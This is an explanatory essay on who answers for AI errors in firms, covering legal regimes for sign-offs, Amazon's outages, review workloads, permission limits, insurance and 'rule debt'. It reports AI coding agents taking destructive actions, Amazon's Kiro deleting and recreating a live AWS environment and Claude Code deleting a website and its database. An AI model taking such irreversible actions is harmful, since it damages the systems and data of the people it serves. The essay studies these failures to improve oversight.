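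Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. They charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She bore some blame because she could have watched the road, but unlike Uber's managers, she had no say over the braking or the size of the crew.

The payables manager is in a similar position if her firm blames her for the $8,400 payment. Her legal protection depends on where she works. A British employment tribunal would ask whether the firm had acted reasonably in dismissing her, and could take her workload into account. Most American employers can dismiss staff without giving a reason.

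Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of them. In a 2022 article he concluded that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies make flawed algorithms seem acceptable. Reviewers' poor record at catching AI errors supports the first point. Telling overseers about automation bias, as the AI Act envisages, may not help much, since the trained physicians in Pakistan still followed wrong advice. Green would require an agency to show that its form of oversight works before relying on it.

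Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, use the term "ethics sinks" for arrangements in which responsibility disappears. They argue that these result from how institutions design their systems and that AI does not have to create them. They call for clear lines of human accountability and for staff who work with AI to be able to verify that it is functioning correctly. They also describe an older practice in government offices, under which officials who follow the rules bear little or no blame for the result. By contrast, someone who reviews AI work may have little discretion but bear most of the blame.

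### What naming someone can achieve

One reply to Elish and Green is that a named person is useful even if she can't catch every error, because she has a reason to demand better controls. Suppose a finance director would lose $200,000 in bonuses and future pay after a serious AI failure. A sampling system would cost the firm $50,000 and cut the chance of such a failure from 10% to 4%. The system would reduce her expected loss by $12,000 and the firm would pay for it, so she will ask for it.

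If the payables manager faced the same loss, she would want the system just as much but couldn't order it. She could only check a little more carefully or look for another job. So naming someone produces better controls only if that person can change the budget, the workload or what the AI is allowed to do. Even then, that person may not choose good controls. If a $5,000 consultant's report would protect the finance director from blame just as well as the system, she may prefer the report.

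The evidence that naming the people responsible works is encouraging but weak. In a 2020 evaluation by the Prudential Regulation Authority, about 95% of firms said the British regime had improved individual behaviour, but they were answering their own supervisor. Addleshaw Goddard notes that the Treasury Committee appears to have heard evidence that fear of personal liability may be discouraging firms from using AI. That suggests managers respond to the threat of liability, though some may be rejecting tools that would make fewer mistakes than their staff.

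### Could she have checked, or did she only sign?

The rules can be compared by asking what happens to someone who approved an AI's error but had no realistic chance of finding it.

| Person | What decides whether she answers for it | Does it help that she could not have checked? |
|---|---|---|
| Director or officer, Delaware | Whether she acted in bad faith | Yes, usually |
| Senior manager, British finance | Whether she took reasonable steps | Yes, unless she should have arranged for someone else to check |
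| Lawyer, American federal courts | Whether she made a reasonable inquiry before signing | Rarely, because citations are easy to check |
| Engineer, Missouri | Whether her seal is on the work | No |
| Overseer, EU AI Act | Nothing, since the duties fall on the firm | It may count against the firm |
| Front-line reviewer without professional status | Mostly her employer's judgement | Only if the employer or a tribunal takes it into account |

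The rule for engineers comes closest to holding someone accountable solely because she signed. It is fair as long as the engineer can refuse to seal work she has not directed. A reviewer who approves 400 invoices a day usually can't refuse without risking her job, so the same rule would be unfair to her.

The British test is the most useful for a flatter firm, because a regulator can apply it to the person who set the reviewer's workload. But it covers only financial firms, and the payables manager doesn't work for one. If a supplier complains about a later payment like the $8,400 one, her finance director can point to her signature, and no regulator will ask him why she had only 36 seconds to review it.

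## What have firms changed after AI errors, and does it restore accountability?

Firms rarely say in public what they change after an AI error. The payables firm, for example, has no reason to announce its $8,400 payment. Amazon is the best-documented exception. Its employees described several outages to journalists in early 2026, and the company published replies. The two sides disagree about how much AI had to do with the outages, but their accounts together show roughly who made the decisions, who checked them and who answered for them.

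### Thirteen hours in December

In February 2026 the Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that a system at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing arm, had gone down for 13 hours in mid-December. Engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, change the system. According to GeekWire's account of the report, Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment" in which the system ran. A senior AWS employee said that engineers had let the agent work without human intervention, and called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

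The newspaper's sources also explained why nobody stopped Kiro, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*. They said the AI tools had the same permissions as staff, and the engineers did not need a second person's approval, which such changes usually require.

Amazon replied within a day that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", not AI. It argued that the same could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. It told the Financial Times that the engineer had broader permissions than expected. The disruption affected only Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers what they are spending, in one of AWS's 39 regions, and no customer had enquired about it. A Reuters report in The Standard places the region in mainland China. Amazon had still added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to production, the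 live systems that customers use.

Amazon also said the newspaper's claim that a second event had affected AWS was "entirely false". A spokesperson then told GeekWire that the second event had taken place elsewhere in Amazon. So there seems to have been a second incident, and the dispute is about where in the company it happened.

Both sides could be right about the cause. Suppose an engineer with excessive permissions wrongly deletes a live environment in one of every 100,000 changes, and an AI agent with the same permissions does so in one of every 10,000. Correct permissions would prevent both errors, but without them, giving the work to the agent makes a wrongful deletion ten times as likely. Amazon's statement addresses only the permissions. Outsiders don't know the real rates, and an agent may well make this mistake less often than people do.

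### Four outages in a week in March

Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, reports that Amazon's retail website then had four high-severity incidents in one week in March. In the worst, shoppers could not check out, see prices or open their accounts for about six hours. An internal document for a meeting about the outages listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a run of incidents that began in the third quarter of 2025. Somebody deleted that reference before the meeting, according to the Financial Times, which saw both versions. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible, wrote that the company had not fully established safeguards for using generative AI. CNBC reported that he promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop.

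Amazon replied that the incidents were unrelated to one another, that none involved AI-written code and that only one involved AI tools. In that incident, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The company still described the cause as "unrelated to AI" and blamed its own systems for letting an engineering team's mistake spread further than it should have.

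Sources disagree most about what Amazon changed. The Financial Times reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer to approve any AI-assisted change. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* explains that Amazon had always had code reviews, so only a separate approval step for AI output would have been new. Rogelberg (2026), in *Proceed with caution*, reports that Amazon denies any such rule exists. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*, a guide for business leaders, treats the extra reviews as fact.

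NDTV, citing Business Insider and internal documents, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" at Amazon covering 335 critical systems, during which engineers had to document each change and get two reviews before releasing it. This may explain the conflict, because a rule for every change to a critical system, whoever or whatever wrote it, would not contradict Amazon's denial that it introduced new approval rules for engineers who work with AI tools. It would also be easier to enforce than a rule for AI-written code alone, because nobody would have to admit to using AI.

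Some engineers told the Financial Times that they were handling more urgent incidents because of job cuts, but Amazon disputes this. The company cut 16,000 corporate jobs in January 2026, after cutting 14,000 in October, mostly middle managers according to Roytburg. Amazon hasn't published a count of incidents before and after the cuts, so outsiders can't tell who is right. Some evidence suggests that reviewers were already stretched. In May 2025 TechSpot's *Amazon engineers say AI has turned coding into an assembly line* reported that some teams had to deliver the same amount of code with half as many developers, while engineers spent more time reviewing what AI had written. In March 2026 an anonymous Amazon engineer told Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, that people rely on AI so much that "essentially they stop reviewing the code altogether", though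 one engineer's account doesn't show how common this is.

### Who decided, who checked and who answered

In December, Kiro had real authority over the change because it chose the plan and carried it out. The engineer had formal authority and could have told it to stop. If the newspaper's sources are right, nobody checked the plan. But whoever set up the permissions had made the most important decision, perhaps long before, by letting one person's tool delete a live environment.

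AWS's public explanation was "user error", which points to the engineer without naming anyone. Inside the company, teams review what went wrong through a process called Correction of Error, and AWS tells its customers that such a review is not for finding someone to blame. Avoiding blame is a sensible way to get people to admit mistakes, but an internal review leaves outsiders dependent on the company's summary. TechRadar notes that AWS never released its internal report on the December outage.

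Amazon's wording also protects Kiro, which it sells to other companies, because an outage caused by an engineer is much less embarrassing than one caused by the agent. Elish's moral crumple zone describes this quite well. However, Amazon's remedy affected more than the engineer, because it changed who can access live systems.

In the March incident that involved AI, the engineer made the decision and acted on it, but could have checked the advice only by knowing that the wiki was out of date. Someone should have been keeping the wiki current, and Amazon said it had updated its internal guidance afterwards.

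A much smaller accident shows how simple accountability is when one person does everything. Nolan describes how the engineer Alexey Grigorev used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to update a website. Because of a setup error on his new laptop, the agent mistook the live site for duplicates and deleted it, along with a database holding years of course material. AWS support helped him restore it. Grigorev wrote that he had "over-relied on the AI agent" and that he had removed the safety checks by letting it make changes from start to finish. He had chosen the tool, its permissions and the lack of review, and he lost the data, so he had both the power and the motive to fix these problems. In a large firm, different people usually set the permissions, the workload and the targets, and the person using the agent may control none of them.

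### Naming an owner

The simplest remedy is to name a person who answers for each AI agent, as Wiles recommends. Werner Vogels, Amazon's chief technology officer, made a similar point in a speech in early December 2025, shortly before the Kiro outage. He stressed that developers are still responsible for the quality of AI-generated software, according to a summary on DEV Community.

The outage suggests that this does little on its own, because an engineer was already responsible for the change and Kiro deleted the environment anyway. But Vogels also said that firms should rely on mechanisms rather than good intentions, and gave Amazon's "Andon Cord" as an example. Named after the cord that Toyota's assembly workers pull to stop the production line, it lets customer-service staff take a faulty product off the website without asking a manager. An owner who can stop the agent, limit what it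 does or refuse more work has similar control, but the payables manager has only a queue of work and none of these powers.

### A second person's approval

Amazon's statement commits it to peer review for access to live systems, and accountants have used the same idea for much longer. A basic rule of internal control is that no one person should be able to add a supplier, approve its invoices and release the payments, because a dishonest or careless person could then do a lot of damage. An AI agent that inherits its user's permissions can easily break this rule. A firm could split the three steps between copies of the same model, but the copies may all misread an invoice in the same way, so at least one step should go to a person or a different system.

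Approval takes time that the firm may not have. Suppose a senior engineer reviews the work of eight juniors, who each produce two changes a day. At 15 minutes per change, the reviews take her four hours. If AI lets the juniors produce three times as much, the reviews take 12 hours. Even if she spends an eight-hour day only on reviews, she has to leave a third of the changes until the next day or cut each review to ten minutes. If the changes wait, the approval rule limits the team to the speed at which she can check its work. Treadwell's "controlled friction" sounds like an attempt to do this deliberately. If she shortens the reviews, the firm keeps its speed and still gets her signature, but she checks the work less thoroughly.

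Each change may also contain more issues. Nolan reports that CodeRabbit, which sells code-review software, studied 470 open-source contributions in late 2025 and found about 1.7 times as many issues in AI-written contributions as in human ones. CodeRabbit has an interest in such a result, and models have improved since. But if the ratio still held, a reviewer with three times as many changes to check would have about five times as many issues to catch.

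Requiring a second approval may help less than it seems to, because each reviewer may be less careful when someone else is also checking. If each finds only 40% of errors instead of the 60% a careful reviewer would find, together they find 64%, hardly more than one careful reviewer.

American audit rules already address this problem. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, managers of listed companies must assess whether their controls over financial reporting work, and at larger companies the auditors test them too. In 2013 the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which regulates auditors, warned that a sign-off by itself provides little or no evidence that a review was effective. Auditors must find out what the reviewer looked at and what she would have followed up. If the payables firm were listed, a manager who spends 36 seconds on each invoice would have trouble passing that test,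 and the firm would have to give her more time or find another control. The rules cover only controls that affect the accounts, so they wouldn't have applied to the change that took down Cost Explorer.

### Limiting what the agent may do

Permission limits work even when people are tired. Amazon's diagnosis of the December outage implies that narrower permissions would have prevented it. Requiring the agent to ask before deleting anything would likewise have protected Grigorev's site.

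Firms often fail to set even simple limits on AI spending. Udinmwen (2026), in *Amazon's AI agents racked up huge bills while executives try to explain*, reports that Amazon spent $1.8 million on a failed AI coding project and that nobody noticed for nearly five months. If the spending was steady, it came to about $84,000 a week, so an alert set at $50,000 a week would have caught it within days. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing*, cites an Axios report that an unnamed company accidentally spent $500 million on Claude in a month after failing to limit its employees' usage.

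Limits don't prevent errors that stay within them. An agent that can pay up to $5,000 without approval can wrongly pay $4,900 a hundred times, so the firm also needs a limit on the daily total. A limit on the AI also wouldn't have stopped the engineer who followed outdated advice, because the AI tool only advised and the engineer acted. Amazon complained that its systems let that one mistake spread too far, which calls for limits on people too.

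Limits do help with accountability, because whoever sets one makes a decision they can understand, and the firm can record the reason for it. A finance director who lets an agent pay up to $5,000 may never see a particular invoice, but he can explain why he chose that figure and what it cost when the agent was wrong.

### Logs that somebody reads

A firm can learn how often its AI is wrong by checking random samples, and logs help it find out why. Wharton recommends audit trails, a way to roll back changes, and making agents cite up-to-date sources. Such citations might have exposed the outdated wiki, but physicians in one experiment mostly deferred to wrong advice when a source seemed to support it.

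Hydari and Muzaffar (2026) point out in *Redrawing the AI Map* that an AI agent given the same task twice can take different steps. To explain an error, a firm therefore needs a record of the steps the agent took that time, including which tools it used and what it did with their results, as well as a log of the outcome.

Logs and samples don't prevent the first error, and they can be expensive in court because claimants can use them. They also help only if someone reads them. Amazon's $1.8 million, for example, presumably appeared in its billing records throughout those five months.

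### Counting the time it takes to review

A firm can pay for checking AI output as it pays for other work, by scheduling time for it. The consulting teams that coped better with AI did this by lowering the hours staff had to bill to clients.

Most productivity measures don't count the extra work that AI output creates for colleagues. Suppose an engineer saves three hours by having AI write a change, and two colleagues each need two extra hours to review it. The firm loses an hour, but the engineer looks faster and the colleagues look slower. Shopify's chief executive, Tobias Lütke, calls AI-generated emails and code that leave more work for colleagues "slop grenades", Osmonbekov reports. Senior staff may do most of this extra work. In a July 2025 survey by the cloud company Fastly, nearly 30% of senior developers said that fixing AI output took up most of the time they had saved, compared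 with 17% of juniors. Some of the juniors may not have noticed what needed fixing.

Amazon has changed its measures, though it has not gone this far. It had set a target for 80% of its developers to use AI for coding every week. According to Osmonbekov, some employees ran AI agents on meaningless tasks to climb an unofficial leaderboard of AI use, which the company closed in May. In October, Terkowitz (2026) told engineers in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* that outcomes matter more than the tools they use. He said that engineers whose work doesn't benefit from AI should document why and tell a manager, and called this "a finding, not a failing". He also called counting lines of code or the amount of text that AI processes a "deeply flawed" way to judge productivity. But he wrote that such measures correlate well with results, and asked managers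 to compare the heaviest and lightest AI users on their teams.

An engineer who no longer has to prove that she uses AI has less reason to send colleagues code she hasn't read. Judging her by results should help too, as long as managers can trace a failure back to her change. But the revised guidelines don't give reviewers any more time, and speed still matters a lot. Bishop (2026) reports in *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* that one AWS team took a new AI model from concept to public release in less than a week.

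### Calling it a tool

In the labelling experiment, managers in firms with AI agents on their organisation charts caught more errors when the label was "AI tool" than when it was "AI employee". Changing the label costs almost nothing, so it may be worth trying in firms that give agents human names, such as the one that called its invoice agent Heath Ledger. But the label changes who feels responsible without changing the workload. It can also work against staff, as when Amazon defended itself by comparing Kiro with "any developer tool" and so presented the outage as the user's mistake.

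### What each remedy would have caught

The table gives a rough judgement of what each remedy would have done in three of the cases.

| Remedy | Kiro deletes a live environment | Engineer follows outdated advice | Agent matches the $8,400 invoice to the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named owner | Nothing, since the engineer was already responsible | Might have helped if the wiki had an owner | Nothing |
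| Second approval | Probably stopped it | Stopped it only if the approver knew the wiki was wrong | Stopped it only if the approver opened the order |
| Permission limits | Stopped it | Reduced the damage | Stopped it if larger payments got a full check |
| Samples and logs | Explained it afterwards | Explained it afterwards | Found it afterwards, if it was in the sample |
| Time to review | Helped only if somebody had to review the plan | Helped only if somebody had to review the change | Probably stopped it |
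| Tool label | Nothing | Nothing | Perhaps a slightly closer look |

Requiring a second approval and giving reviewers time restore a real check only when firms do both, because a required reviewer without time just signs, and time without a required review goes to something else. Sampling also restores a check, though a late one, if somebody examines the sample. Permission limits replace a checker for the errors they cover. A named owner and a tool label mainly settle whom to blame, unless the owner can also change the agent's limits or workload.

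### Can the supplier answer for it?

A firm can also try to pass the consequences to somebody outside it. Since 2023 Microsoft, Google and OpenAI have offered many business customers an indemnity, a promise to cover certain losses if someone claims that AI output infringes copyright. These indemnities matter to a publisher, but they don't cover a wrong payment or a deleted database.

For other losses, software contracts commonly cap what the supplier owes at about a year's fees. If the payables firm pays $2,000 a month for its agent, the cap would be $24,000. That would cover the $3,600 overpayment but not $100,000 of spoiled food in a cold store. A large customer may negotiate a higher cap, which would give the supplier more reason to make its agent reliable.

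The customer must also show that the supplier was at fault. If Kiro had deleted a customer's environment, AWS could have told the customer what it told the Financial Times, that somebody had misconfigured the permissions. The customer would need good logs to prove otherwise. An indemnity may therefore push a firm to keep better records, but it doesn't put anybody in a position to catch the error.

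### Insurers that exclude AI, and insurers that sell cover for it

In 2026, firms can no longer be sure that their ordinary liability insurance covers AI errors, though many would expect it to. In January, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude claims arising from generative AI from general liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley had drafted a broader "absolute" exclusion for policies that cover directors' decisions and professional mistakes. Each insurer chooses whether to use such clauses, so two similar firms may have different cover.

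Insurers worry most about losses that happen at the same time. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 firms, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $400,000 to an AI error. If the errors are independent, the insurer nearly always pays between $32 million and $48 million a year and can set its prices accordingly. If all the firms use the same model and it fails for all of them at once, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $4 billion in the other. Both cases average $40 million a year, but few insurers could survive a $4 billion loss.

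Start-ups have begun to sell AI insurance. In 2025 Armilla started to offer policies, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pay when an AI system performs worse than it did in testing, such as when a chatbot's accuracy drops from 95% to 85%. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company tests AI agents against its own standard and arranges insurance for them. A performance-based policy would not cover the $8,400 payment if the agent's overall error rate was no higher than promised, so the supplier or the payables firm would bear that loss.

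An insurer can give firms a reason to check by charging more to those that don't. In the cold store, an insurer that covers the full loss and knows whether the firm reviews would set premiums that give the firm the same reason to review as strict liability does. But a firm with only $25,000 to lose would not buy the policy voluntarily, because insurance and review together cost at least $1,000 a consignment, while going without both costs it only $500. The law or the firm's customers would have to require it to buy insurance.

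The insurer also needs a way to tell whether someone reviewed a decision or only signed off on it, which is a problem auditors share. If it accepts signatures as proof of review, it will charge less for a control that doesn't work and pay more claims until it finds out. Unlike a single firm, an insurer sees many firms' errors and can compare their controls with their losses. Little public data of this kind exists yet because most of the policies are new.

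Insurance pays the supplier or customer who suffered the loss, but someone in the firm still has to explain it. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority separates compensation from accountability by prohibiting firms from insuring anyone against its fines. A bank can insure against having to compensate customers for an AI error, but not against a senior manager's fine.

### Which work a firm can buy in

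According to Hydari and Muzaffar, whether a firm can hand over responsibility depends on the work. Their theory concerns AI agents that answer a request by combining several companies' services. Such agents make it cheap to buy work in small pieces, so economists would normally expect firms to buy more from outside. Hydari and Muzaffar argue that this holds only where responsibility can move with the work.

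They distinguish the interface boundary, where people start a task and the software routes it, from the accountability boundary, where the evidence, review, sign-off and responsibility sit. AI can move the first without moving the second. Whether it's safe to separate them depends on verification cost, or how expensive it is to find out whether the output is correct, complete and fit to act on. It also depends on whether the responsibility can pass to somebody else through a contract, a certificate or insurance.

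| | Responsibility can pass to another party | Responsibility cannot pass |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to check | Buy the task as a separate component, such as reading data from invoices | Keep the task with whoever signs, such as filing a document in court |
| Expensive to check | Keep the task with whoever reviews it, such as a certified translation of a contract | Keep the task with whoever signs, such as an audit opinion |

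A firm can keep a task together without doing it in-house. For example, it can hire an agency that translates a contract, has a second translator check it and certifies the result. Having a general AI agent translate the contract and then asking a manager who can't read Japanese to approve it is riskier. Many jobs mix outside and in-house work. In legal work, a firm might buy in the drafting and keep the final review and filing with its lawyer.

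Verification cost still matters when the supplier guarantees the result, because the customer can claim only for the errors it finds. If checking an invoice costs the customer $5 and errors cost it an average of $3 an invoice, it won't check, and the supplier will rarely have to pay. The guarantee then gives the supplier little reason to be careful, which supports the theory's claim that a high cost of checking is enough by itself to keep the work and the review together.

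The theory has no data to support it yet. Hydari and Muzaffar illustrate it with examples from documents, law, audits, medical advice and procurement, and state seven propositions for others to test. They assume that customers care about being able to defend what they do with AI output. A firm that lets a manager sign 400 invoices a day may not care enough, and would then buy the AI's work without the evidence behind it. The manager would be responsible for payments whose records the AI supplier holds.

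Hydari and Muzaffar also describe a problem inside the firm that they call "rule debt". Accounting software used to contain many of a firm's rules, such as who approves what, along with a history of changes. With an AI agent, a rule can be a sentence in somebody's instructions. Suppose the payables manager tells the agent to ignore price differences below 2%, and a colleague tells it to pay one favoured supplier early. Nobody tests these rules, records when they changed or compares them with company policy. If the manager leaves and the firm has already cut the layer of managers above her, perhaps nobody knows about the 2% rule until an auditor asks about it.

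A named owner could do more than take the blame if she had to approve every standing instruction to the invoice agent and record the reason for it. This would take minutes a week, however many invoices the agent handles. She still could not check 400 payments a day, but when the finance director asks why the firm paid a supplier too much, she could find the rule that allowed it and change it.
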